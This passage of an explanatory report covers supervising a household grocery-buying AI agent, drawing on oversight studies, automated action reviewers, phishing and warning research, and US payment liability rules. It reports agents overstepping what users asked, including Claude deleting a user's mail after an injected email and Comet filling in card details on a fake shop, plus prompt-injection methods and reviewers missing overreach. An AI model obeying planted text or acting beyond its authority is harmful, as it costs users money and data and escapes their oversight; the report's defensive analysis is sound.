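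Planting errors would be the clearest way to test whether a user is paying attention, since a user who never disagrees with the agent may be inattentive or may have a very good agent. The other measures are easier to collect, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies could use them for workplace surveillance and people may start trying to improve their scores instead of their supervision.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when customers let its agents run, but its argument has some independent support, since volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests in the experiment with invoices and other office tasks. This doesn't show that a household can rely on interruptions instead. Claude Code's users were present during these sessions,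 and software is unusually easy to test before release. The grocery agent places orders while everyone is asleep, so nobody will interrupt it unless it sends an alert.

### What people miss when they check

When researchers plant errors in an agent's work, they know exactly what a supervisor should find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28% of these tasks in the first round and 51% in the second. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

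Most participants checked the agent's work, but they often checked the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded result, they went beyond the required test, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to review its own code. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have. Similarly, a parent who checks only that the grocery bill is under $80 won't notice that the agent bought the wrong milk.

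The results give each reading some support. People who said they had more experience with agents were no better at fixing defects, which makes it less likely that practice alone produces better supervisors. But advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Participants improved between rounds after seeing how their first three programs performed, so people may supervise better when someone shows them what they missed. Practice could also explain part of the gain.

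A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure. They fixed 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, but those 11 tasks came from only six people. If the effect is real, a family that has just received a wrong order will check the next delivery carefully but may stop checking after one good week.

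Better displays can speed up review without making it more accurate. In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped them find errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A short review time is therefore hard to interpret, because it could result from either a good display or inattention.

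### Letting software approve the actions

If people are unreliable at approving routine actions, software can review those actions instead and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading a file go through automatically, and a second AI model checks the rest against the user's request. If the second model blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and consult the user.

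Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

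Because the miss rate is based on only 52 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or from about half the reported figure to nearly twice it. The interval also assumes that the cases are typical. Anthropic found them because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The company recommends the system over running without approvals, but not as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

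*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar reviewer at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. It seldom interrupts people, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions it misses.

Fewer requests may not make people judge the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's simulated day, the automated reviewer cut requests from 18 to 10 but still sent participants all seven excess actions. Participants approved 46% of these excess actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. About a third of those without the reviewer accepted the unrequested $12 travel insurance, compared with half of those with it. The latter may have assumed the reviewer had already removed anything harmful, or they may have wanted insurance.

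### Widening and shrinking the agent's authority

An agent that has just made a serious mistake shouldn't keep the same freedom as one that has worked well for months. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November 2026, proposes a way to adjust an agent's authority while it works. The principal sets a ceiling, and the system decides how much of that authority the current evidence supports. In simplified notation:

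authority now ≤ ceiling set by the principal

evidence counts only if valid(e, t) ∧ applicable(e, X)

Here e is a piece of evidence, t is the time, and X is the current situation, including the agent's software, its recent behaviour and outside conditions. Evidence can be valid but no longer applicable. The grocery agent's ten correct orders remain part of its record after the provider replaces the underlying model, but they are much weaker evidence of how the new model will behave.

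The paper's main example is an agent that trades in financial markets. Suppose its owner tested it in calm markets and then allowed it to trade alone. A severe disruption makes those tests a poor guide, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system could then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require human approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. New evidence could restore the agent's authority, but never beyond the limit set by the owner.

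A reduction in the agent's authority also has to apply to actions that are already waiting. In the paper's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit, which creates version 42. A final check rejects the old approval, and the order needs a new one under the current limit. For the household, if the agent prepared a $78 basket on Friday and the parents cut the limit to $50 on Saturday, this check would stop the order from going through on Sunday.

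The author tested the method only in software, with a simulated broker and scripted trading scenarios. It worked in those tests, but it can respond only to changes it detects, and people must still decide how much evidence justifies more authority. That is hard for a household. To be 95% confident that an agent gets no more than 2% of orders wrong, the parents would need about 149 correct orders in a row, assuming errors are independent. At one order a week, this would take nearly three years. One bad order can justify reducing the agent's authority, but the parents will seldom have enough evidence of their own to expand it.

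### A supervision schedule for the grocery agent

The household can combine these methods, using approval while the agent is new and brief reviews once it has a record:

| When | What happens | What the parents do |
|---|---|---|
| First two orders | The agent prepares a basket and waits | Correct it and approve it |
| Each later order | The shop sends an alert with the items, total and cancellation deadline | Cancel if something is clearly wrong |
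| Any refused payment, new sign-in or attempt to change the address | The shop or card company sends an urgent alert | Pause the agent and find out why |
| Every Sunday | Two-minute review | Compare the receipt with the food that arrived, and check one price at the other shop |
| Every week | The card company enforces the $80 ceiling | Lower the limit if less will do |
| After a wrong order | The agent goes back to waiting for approval | Restore its authority after three correct orders |
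| 3 January 2027 | A reminder arrives | Decide whether to renew, and on what terms |
| 10 January 2027 | The permission expires | Nothing, unless they want to renew |

The alerts come from the shops and the card company because a mistaken or hijacked agent might report that everything was fine. There should be about one routine alert a week, few enough for someone to read. Requiring three correct orders after a mistake is a compromise. Three orders prove little, but the parents won't want to approve every basket until January.

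At $20 an hour, thirteen two-minute Sunday reviews cost about $8.70 of a parent's time, which is more than the $6.24 expected loss from ordinary mistakes over the three months. The reviews make more sense as protection against a mistake that repeats every week, or against an agent that favours the shop's more expensive brand. They have to be short, because ten-minute reviews would cost about $43 over the same period, which is hard to justify for groceries.

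The parents can also test their own attention. One of them could secretly add a jar of olives to an order and see whether the other notices on Sunday. If not, they could swap jobs for a few weeks. If neither parent has opened a receipt since November, they should let the permission expire on 10 January and renew it only when one of them has time to check the orders.

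## Which protections against earlier internet threats still work

Security researchers studied inattention long before households had to review what AI agents did for them. For more than twenty years, organisations have trained people to spot fraudulent email, warned them about dangerous websites and asked them to approve what each app may do. Other protections, such as spam filters, work without any effort from the user. A household with an agent still has all of these, but their designers mostly assumed that a person would be reading the screen.

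### What phishing training achieved

A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten imitation phishing messages. The hospital had randomly divided its staff into five groups. Employees in four groups saw some kind of lesson if they clicked, while those in the control group saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

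The trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the message mattered far more than the training: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference, as employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those overdue to repeat it.

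The lessons reached few people and often failed to hold their attention. Only employees who clicked saw one, about a tenth of the staff in a typical exercise. Hundreds of people avoided seven messages, and so saw no lesson, before falling for the eighth. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than people who had received one without finishing it. Those who finished may have been more careful employees already, but Ho and colleagues point out that carefulness alone should then have produced a similar difference among people given a static page of advice, and it did not.

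By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. If each message has a chance p of fooling someone, the chance of at least one click in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10% and n at 8, the formula gives 57%, close to what happened. Lowering p by 1.7 percentage points reduces the result only to about 50%. The formula assumes that messages are independent and have the same odds of success, which wasn't true of the real ones, but it shows why a small improvement per message gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

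The trial also produced an accidental comparison between the lessons and filtering. The hospital had to set Microsoft's mail filter to let the imitations through. For one part of the control group in each of two months, somebody set this up wrongly, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the messages. Imitations from a commercial supplier may be easier to catch than a criminal's email, so this doesn't measure how good the filter is. Still, those employees had almost no imitations to judge, whereas the lessons prevented roughly one click for every 59 messages.

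This study covered one hospital system and used training materials from two suppliers. But Ho and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of 14,000 corporate employees over 15 months, which found no benefit from this kind of training and some evidence of harm. Most of the older studies with better results used laboratory volunteers who had agreed to sit through the lesson.

### When people obey a warning

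A warning has an advantage over a lesson because it appears at the moment of danger. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymised reports from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to see what people did after more than 25 million warnings. These are the shares of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site:

| Subject of the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
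| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most of the warnings in the first two rows, a much higher rate than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. Nearly all of those warnings were correct. A certificate is digital proof that the browser has reached the right server. Certificate errors often come from legitimate sites that are badly configured, so people who see many of these false alarms have some reason to click past the next one.

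The gap between the browsers in the last row is partly due to how dismissals were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again at every visit, so one person returning to one harmless site could add many dismissals to Chrome's total. Chrome also refused to open some important sites when their certificates failed. Akhawe and Felt calculate that these refusals could account for up to 15 of the 37 points, because they removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed.

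The users had all agreed to share data with the browser makers, so they may have been less cautious than average. Technical skill didn't seem to help much. Users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers, who are probably more expert, often dismissed warnings more readily than other users. People clicked on "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which is discouraging for anyone designing an agent that puts important details behind a similar link.

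The two browsers also responded differently when an ordinary page tried to load a component from a known malicious address. Chrome replaced the page with a warning, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that users disbelieved some of these warnings because they trusted the site. Firefox blocked the component without showing a warning, so its protection didn't depend on users believing one.

### What repetition does to attention

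Browser warnings are fairly rare. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tested what happens when people see several security warnings a day. Participants downloaded and ranked three apps every weekday for three weeks, and before each installation a notice listed what the app would be able to do. About a third of the notices included something alarming. The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of 4.7 notices a day.

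At the start, participants cancelled 87% of the installations with alarming permissions. By the end, this had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same design of notice, but only to 76% among those whose notices kept changing in appearance. Participants still knew which permissions were risky. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6 out of 7 on average and about the safe ones at 2.

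No app harmed anyone during the experiment, so participants may have reasonably concluded that the notices were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that people kept obeying the changing notices, even though these were equally harmless to ignore. This supports their view that habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, was at least part of the cause. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-scan study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning.

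Attention partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, so asking less often helps. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who grow used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. This effect is weaker when a warning looks different or requires a different action. The grocery household probably already gets delivery notices and discount offers from both shops. If an alert about a changed delivery address arrives in the same form, a parent may swipe it away with the rest. A text message from the card company would be more likely to get noticed.

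This is also the best available evidence on how approval fatigue might develop among users of agents. It comes from phone apps, so it can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Permission screens and requests for account access

Some warnings fail because people don't understand them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or not install the app.

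In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permission list during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42% of participants didn't know that such permissions existed. Survey participants also answered questions about what an app could do with each of three permissions, and only 3% answered all three correctly.

The permission list gave even careful readers a false impression of safety. One question was about the camera permission, which the researchers thought covered only new photographs and recordings. They later discovered that every app could view the user's photo library without any permission.

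Android has since changed its design, but even under the old one, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority might protect other users by writing reviews. The same could work for agents, since one customer who reads the settings closely can warn thousands of others.

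Requests for access to an online account are harder still to judge. An attacker can register an app under a harmless name and send people to their mail provider's genuine sign-in page to approve the app's access to their mail. The page's address is correct, and the attacker never needs the password. If the user agrees, the provider issues the attacker an access token like the one a legitimate agent holds. Changing the password afterwards may not cancel the token.

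Agents make this trick more convincing. A few years ago, a request from an unknown app to read all of someone's mail would have looked odd. A grocery assistant now has an ordinary reason to make that request, so a fraudulent assistant's permission screen can match a real one's word for word. The household therefore has to decide whether to trust the company before reaching that screen.

### The cost of being careful

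It is tempting to conclude that users are lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that they are making a reasonable bargain. Security advice costs everyone a little time every day, but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. In his notation, advice is worth following only if

Δcost < Δp × H

where Δcost is the extra effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim.

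He applies this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He puts direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for about 2.6 minutes of attention a year. If everybody spent a minute a day reading addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, more than 200 times the direct losses.

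The advice about web addresses also keeps growing as criminals adapt to it. Users first learned to distrust addresses made of numbers, then to look for misspellings, then to check the ending. Then they had to learn that a bank's real name can appear at the front of an address that belongs to someone else. Some legitimate banks also use addresses that don't contain their names.

Herley claims only that following the advice takes more effort than it is worth, not that the advice is useless. His loss figure is old, and it leaves out the hours that victims spend recovering their accounts, although he counts such hours in other examples. The argument also depends on averages. People pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average because they couldn't bear the worst loss, and someone might reasonably spend more than 33 cents' worth of effort to avoid losing control of a mailbox.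 His stronger point is that attention is limited and each new rule uses up some of it.

The same calculation is useful for a family with an agent. Suppose the agent reads 20 messages a day and a parent spends ten seconds checking that each is harmless. Over thirteen weeks that takes about five hours, or $101 at $20 an hour. Calling the shop for five minutes whenever somebody asks to change the delivery address costs $1.67 each time at the same rate, and may never be necessary.

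### Protections that work unnoticed

A default that blocks a threat before anyone sees it requires no attention from the user, and it doesn't become less effective with repetition. Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. In an announcement of new rules for senders, it said Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At a rate of exactly 99.9%, about 15 million would still get through daily across all of Gmail's users. Google doesn't explain how it counts the messages it fails to block, and some that get past the filter may be missing from the count.

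Google now requires anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove that they are who they claim to be. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells email authentication. Criminals can still authenticate addresses of their own, but the rules make it harder to forge a real shop's address without requiring customers to learn anything.

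App stores do something similar. Google (2026) says it stopped more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from reaching its Play store in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It also kept 255,000 apps from accessing sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*. heise online's *Google* gives 2.36 million blocked apps for 2024. Google attributes the fall to better prevention and may be right, but the total would also fall if the store had become worse at spotting bad apps. TechRadar adds that Google's scanner found 27 million malicious apps outside the Play store, so people who install software from elsewhere lose much of the benefit of review.

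Defaults can cause errors that users seldom see. A spam filter can hide a real order confirmation, and a grocery agent that never sees the confirmation might order everything again. Nobody has measured filters, reviews and training on the same attacks, so they can't be ranked exactly. But the evidence shows that when a protection depends on people noticing something, its success rate varies enormously with wording and falls with repetition, so it makes sense for a household to work on settings first.

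### The agent reads the suspicious message

The protections that rely on people all depend on the victim seeing the deceptive message. In prompt injection, the agent reads that message, and the user may never open the page that contains it. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow. A sentence in a product review, addressed to any shopping assistant that reads it, may therefore influence the agent as if the user had written it.

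This removes whatever protection the parent's suspicion provided. It also means more hostile text gets read, because people ignore most of their mail while an agent may read all of it, including words too faint for a person to see.

Attackers can also rehearse, because anyone can subscribe to a popular agent, try different wordings in private and keep the one that works. The same wording may then work on many other copies of that agent. People vary more than copies of an agent do, and even the vacation message fooled fewer than a third of the hospital's staff. Spam filters may miss a planted instruction, because their makers developed them largely against messages that fool people, and the instruction needs no suspicious link or attachment. It can also sit on a genuine shop's website, which mail filters don't examine.

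Agents are better than people at checking web addresses, because software doesn't get bored and can compare every address with an approved list using very little computation. Herley objected that reading addresses takes too much human attention. That objection doesn't apply when a program does the reading, as long as text on the page can't make the program skip the check.

### Tests on agents

In *Scamlexity* (2025), Guardio, a company that sells browser security, built a fake Walmart website and asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket and filled in the user's saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. In others, it stopped or left the user to complete the payment. Guardio also sent a fake bank email, and Comet opened the link and treated the phishing page as genuine. Guardio didn't publish success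 rates, and it profits from concern about such attacks. Still, the tests show that an agent can go through every step of a scam on its user's behalf, including those where a person might have hesitated.

There are firmer numbers on planted instructions. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on 123 test cases against a version of Claude that operates the Chrome browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. By November, Anthropic was reporting an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test where the attacker could adapt. It still called this a meaningful risk.

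A developer ran these tests on its own product, and the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The improvement looks real, and later models may do better again. But here too, repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If 1% of well-made attacks succeed and an agent faces five a week for thirteen weeks, the chance that at least one works is about 48%. Most families' agents would surely face fewer, while the agent of a company with a public address might face more.

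Legitimate shops can also mislead an agent through dark patterns. These are page designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked extra or a hard-to-find refusal button. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 16 kinds on agents, on people and on people supervising agents. The agents often failed to recognise the pattern, and sometimes recognised it but carried on because they prioritised finishing the task. Human supervision helped, but it took effort and could narrow people's attention. For the grocery agent, the most likely example is a delivery scheme that the shop adds to the basket by default. The household's rule against memberships covers this in principle, but the spending limit wouldn't stop it in a week when the groceries cost little.

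A person at an approval screen is only a weak second defence against planted text, as Hossain and colleagues' experiment with the invoices showed.

### Seven habits, reconsidered

Families have learned sensible habits from earlier threats, and the ones that never depended on recognising an attack should carry over best.

The clearest example of an earlier protection that still works is giving each program only the access it needs, such as the grocery agent's read-only access to the mailbox. Limiting access has become more valuable because an agent may act on anything it reads. But it still can't protect the information the agent needs for its work.

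A separate account with a low balance works for the same reason. Suppose a family keeps $6,000 in its main account and pays for groceries from another that holds $100. A thief who gets the card details from the agent can take at most $100, even without a refund. The family has to turn off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, which could let the thief draw on the main account. The separate account also doesn't protect the mailbox.

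Confirmation through a second channel needs more care than it used to. People have learned to call the bank on a known number instead of replying to its email, and many services send a one-time code by a separate route. This works because an attacker who controls one route probably doesn't control the other. If a shop sends its codes to the mailbox that the agent reads, the agent controls both routes, and so does anyone who hijacks it. The shop or card company should send the code directly to a parent's phone, in a message that states the actual amount and address. Vance and colleagues' results suggest reserving these requests for rare events, such as a new delivery address.

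People were advised to distrust urgency because fraudsters hurry them so that they won't stop to think, and a person can learn to treat panic as a warning. An agent can't rely on that feeling, and it may take "urgent" as a reason to put a task first. The email in Anthropic's test used a claim about security in much this way. A household can use a delay instead, since groceries can nearly always wait a day. If changes to the address, the card or the spending limit take effect only after 24 hours and a notice to both parents, an attacker gains very little from a false emergency.

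Checking the address works better for software than for people, provided the software simply compares it with a stored address. Password managers already do this by offering a saved password only on the site where the user saved it. Asking the agent whether a shop "looks genuine" is less reliable, as the false Walmart showed. A list of two approved shops would have stopped that purchase, but it wouldn't protect against an instruction planted in a review on one of the approved sites.

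Installing only vetted add-ons still helps, but review covers less of the danger than it used to. Suppose the family connects its agent to a recipe service. A reviewer could find harmful code in the connector before publication, but the agent also reads text that the service sends, and the service can change that text after the review. A family should install few connectors and remove unused ones, because each is another source of text from strangers.

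Installing updates promptly is still worthwhile because they repair known faults in the browser, the phone and the agent's own software. But one update can't fix prompt injection, which isn't a single fault. An update can also change how the agent interprets an old instruction, so the parents should check the first basket after a major update.

| Habit | Why it protected people | What changes with an agent | Verdict |
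|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | A program can't misuse what it can't reach | The agent reads more hostile text, so limits matter more | Keep, and make it stricter |
| Separate account with a low balance | It caps the money at risk | The cap works the same way, but doesn't cover data | Keep, without overdraft or automatic top-up |
| Confirmation through a second channel | An attacker rarely controls both routes | The agent may control both, for example if codes arrive by email | Keep, on a device that the agent can't use |
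| Distrust of urgency | Panic served as a signal to stop | The agent may give urgent text priority | Replace with a compulsory delay |
| Checking the address | It exposed some imitation sites, at a high cost in attention | Software can compare addresses every time | Replace with a list of approved sites |
| Installing only vetted add-ons | Reviewers removed much harmful code | Harmful text can arrive after the review | Keep, but expect less from it |
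| Prompt updates | They closed known faults | They don't end prompt injection, and may change behaviour | Keep, and check the next order |

These verdicts are based mainly on how each protection works. Nobody has run a trial comparing households that follow the whole list with households that don't. The protections in the first two rows are the most likely to work because they don't require the parent, the agent or a filter to recognise an attack.

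### A mistake with no attacker

Every protection in the table was developed to counter attackers. Filters look for hostile messages, store reviewers look for hostile apps, and warnings tell users that a site may belong to a criminal. No attacker is involved when an agent misreads "more milk, please" and orders the wrong kind. A parent made the request, the family chose the agent, and the shop is on the approved list.

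Summer Yue's email is a more serious case. The agent that deleted her messages had received a genuine request from her to organise them, so better phishing training or spam filters would have made no difference. A second channel would have helped only if the mail service had required confirmation through it before deleting so many messages.

Reports from victims are also more useful against fraud than against misread requests. Once somebody reports a phishing site, a browser maker can add it to a blocklist and protect millions of people the same day. A report of one family's trouble with lactose-free milk would hardly help another family, because the misunderstanding depended on what the first family meant by an ordinary word. Developers can make agents better at interpreting requests in general, but they can't prevent such misunderstandings by distributing a list of past ones.

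The closest precedents are protections against human error. Offices limit what a new employee can sign for, and computers keep deleted files in a recycle bin. Giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping a low balance in the account it spends from also help, whatever the reason the agent went wrong. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so a family would have time to recover them unless the agent also had permission to delete them permanently.

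## Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong

Unlike a deleted file, which can be restored from a recycle bin, money that an agent has paid to a shop comes back only if somebody returns it. Suppose the grocery household had no intent record, and the agent's mistaken $480 order, including 48 tins of tomatoes, went through. In the United States, the parents' bank probably wouldn't have to refund the amount above the $80 weekly limit they had set, though they might expect it to.

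The parents could ask for their money back from the bank or card company that made the payment, the shop that received it, or the company that provides the agent. Their chances depend on whom they ask and how the agent paid.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E sets US rules for electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes it with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

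There is a large exception for anyone to whom the consumer has given an "access device", such as a card or a PIN. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the comments, the consumer is "fully liable" even if a family member or co-worker exceeds instructions. If a consumer lends a nephew a debit card for $80 of groceries and he spends $480, the consumer is liable for the full $480.

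A bank would probably treat the agent like the nephew. The law firm's guide on Mondaq calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled", whether the user gave the credentials to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for US retail banks, is less definite about how the rules apply to agents, but it warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

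Telling the bank changes who pays for later orders. If the parents notify it on Monday that the agent is no longer allowed to pay, and the agent spends another $480 on Tuesday, they have a good case that the second payment is unauthorised. Switching the agent off in its own app may not be enough, because the bank might never find out.

The family could lose $480 to its own agent, but it would lose at most $50 to a pickpocket if it reported the stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets that limit. A later report can raise the loss to $500, and a consumer who leaves an unauthorized payment on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more.

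### Can software be a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. Lawyers could fit an agent into the rule in several ways:

| How a court might see the agent | Who started the $480 payment | Who pays for the first order | Who pays for an order after the parents notify the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the household's tool | The parents | The household | Unclear, since no other person is making payments |
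| As part of its provider's service | The provider, which is an organisation | The household, because it gave the provider the card details | The bank |
| As something the rule doesn't cover | No person | Probably the household | Unclear |

The law firm Proskauer cites the official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as support for treating the agent as a tool. Under those comments, the user of a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. Proskauer adds that this reasoning may become less convincing as agents become more autonomous.

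A transfer counts as unauthorised only if a person started it. A parent who gave their card to a program might argue that the exception for shared cards can't apply, because a program isn't a person. But if no person started the transfer, it wasn't unauthorised, and the parent isn't protected even without the exception.

The parents have a better argument if the agent pays with a token that works only for the agent. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer can use to start a transfer, so perhaps the parents never handed one over. The outcome would then depend on whether the agent had actual authority to spend $480, and it didn't. A bank would reply that the parents gave the agent access to the account, whatever form the credential took.

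### Credit cards and Regulation Z

For credit cards, Regulation Z (CFPB, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*) treats a payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. In that case, the cardholder owes at most $50.

This definition is harder for the household to meet because it includes apparent authority. The shop has filled the agent's orders from the family's own account for weeks, so it has some reason to believe the family approves of them. State law decides whether that is enough to establish apparent authority. In a case on FindLaw about a company's American Express card, both sides agreed that the woman who used it had neither actual nor implied authority, but the court still had to consider apparent authority. Under the official comments, cardholders are also liable when a family member or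 co-worker exceeds instructions, until the cardholder notifies the card company.

However, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also lets credit card users dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. They can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, which may take up to 90 days. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, which covers debit cards, lists no equivalent error.

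The regulation's examples include delivery of the wrong quantity, but the shop delivered the 48 tins the agent ordered, so the parents would have to argue that the agent's order wasn't their agreement. Refusing the delivery at the door would help them show that they hadn't accepted the goods, although the regulation's example of a refusal involves goods that didn't match the contract.

If a customer disputes an agent's purchase and the card company accepts the dispute, the shop usually bears the loss. According to the guide on Mondaq, customers who merely dislike an agent's choice have a reason to describe it as a delivery failure. Too many of these disputes can lead a payment processor to penalise a shop or drop it. In *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?*, Monica Eaton, who runs Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with disputed payments, describes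 cases where nobody stole the card and the merchant made no mistake, yet the customer wants a refund.

### Can the household undo the contract?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that, according to Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted. Under it, two programs can make a binding contract even if no human reviews the terms. In an example from the official comments, an owner programs a computer to reorder stock within set parameters and is responsible for the orders it places. The grocery agent's case is very similar, except that its $480 order was outside the parameters.

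The Act also lets individuals undo an error they made while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*). They must promptly report the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and they must not have used them. The obvious case is someone who types 48 instead of 4 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page.

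The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly, as letting people undo purchases by their own shopping agents if they had no opportunity to correct an error. That reading would greatly help the grocery household, because nobody reviews its orders before the agent pays.

The wording makes this doubtful, because Arizona's rule covers errors by an individual, and in the $480 case the agent made the error. "Another person" also seems to mean the other party to the sale, and the parents never dealt with the shop's software. The parents could reply that the agent belongs to its provider, which is another person, and that their own error was giving it an unclear request. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of change or error* leaves slightly more room for this argument because it refers to the electronic agent "of a person". But it still requires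 the buyer to notify "the other person", which again seems to mean the seller.

If a court did accept the broad reading, a shop or provider couldn't avoid it through its terms. The District of Columbia's version, on Justia, prevents the parties from changing the error rule by agreement. The parents might also be able to use the rule against the card company, because Regulation Z lets cardholders raise their defences against a shop with the card company if they have first tried to settle with the shop. The purchase must generally be over $50 and in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home. The right covers only what they still owe on the charge, so they lose it for any part they pay before complaining.

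### Why the dispute with the provider is least settled

Regulations E and Z deal mainly with banks and card companies, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act deals with buyers and sellers. None of the three determines what an agent's provider owes its user. According to the guide on Mondaq, courts will have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

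Proskauer gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The user may have to pay the shop and then seek repayment from the developer. But the terms of early products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did, and some also made users cover claims arising from its use. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if it found them grossly unfair, but for most families a court case would cost much more than $480.

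The parents would have a relatively strong claim over the $480 order, because they set an $80 limit and the agent exceeded it. Their claim over the wrong milk would be much weaker. The provider could reasonably say that "more milk, please" didn't specify lactose-free, and the parents could reasonably answer that the agent should have inferred it from their past orders. The provider also holds most of the evidence about how the agent interpreted its instructions.

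### The $480 order, paid three ways

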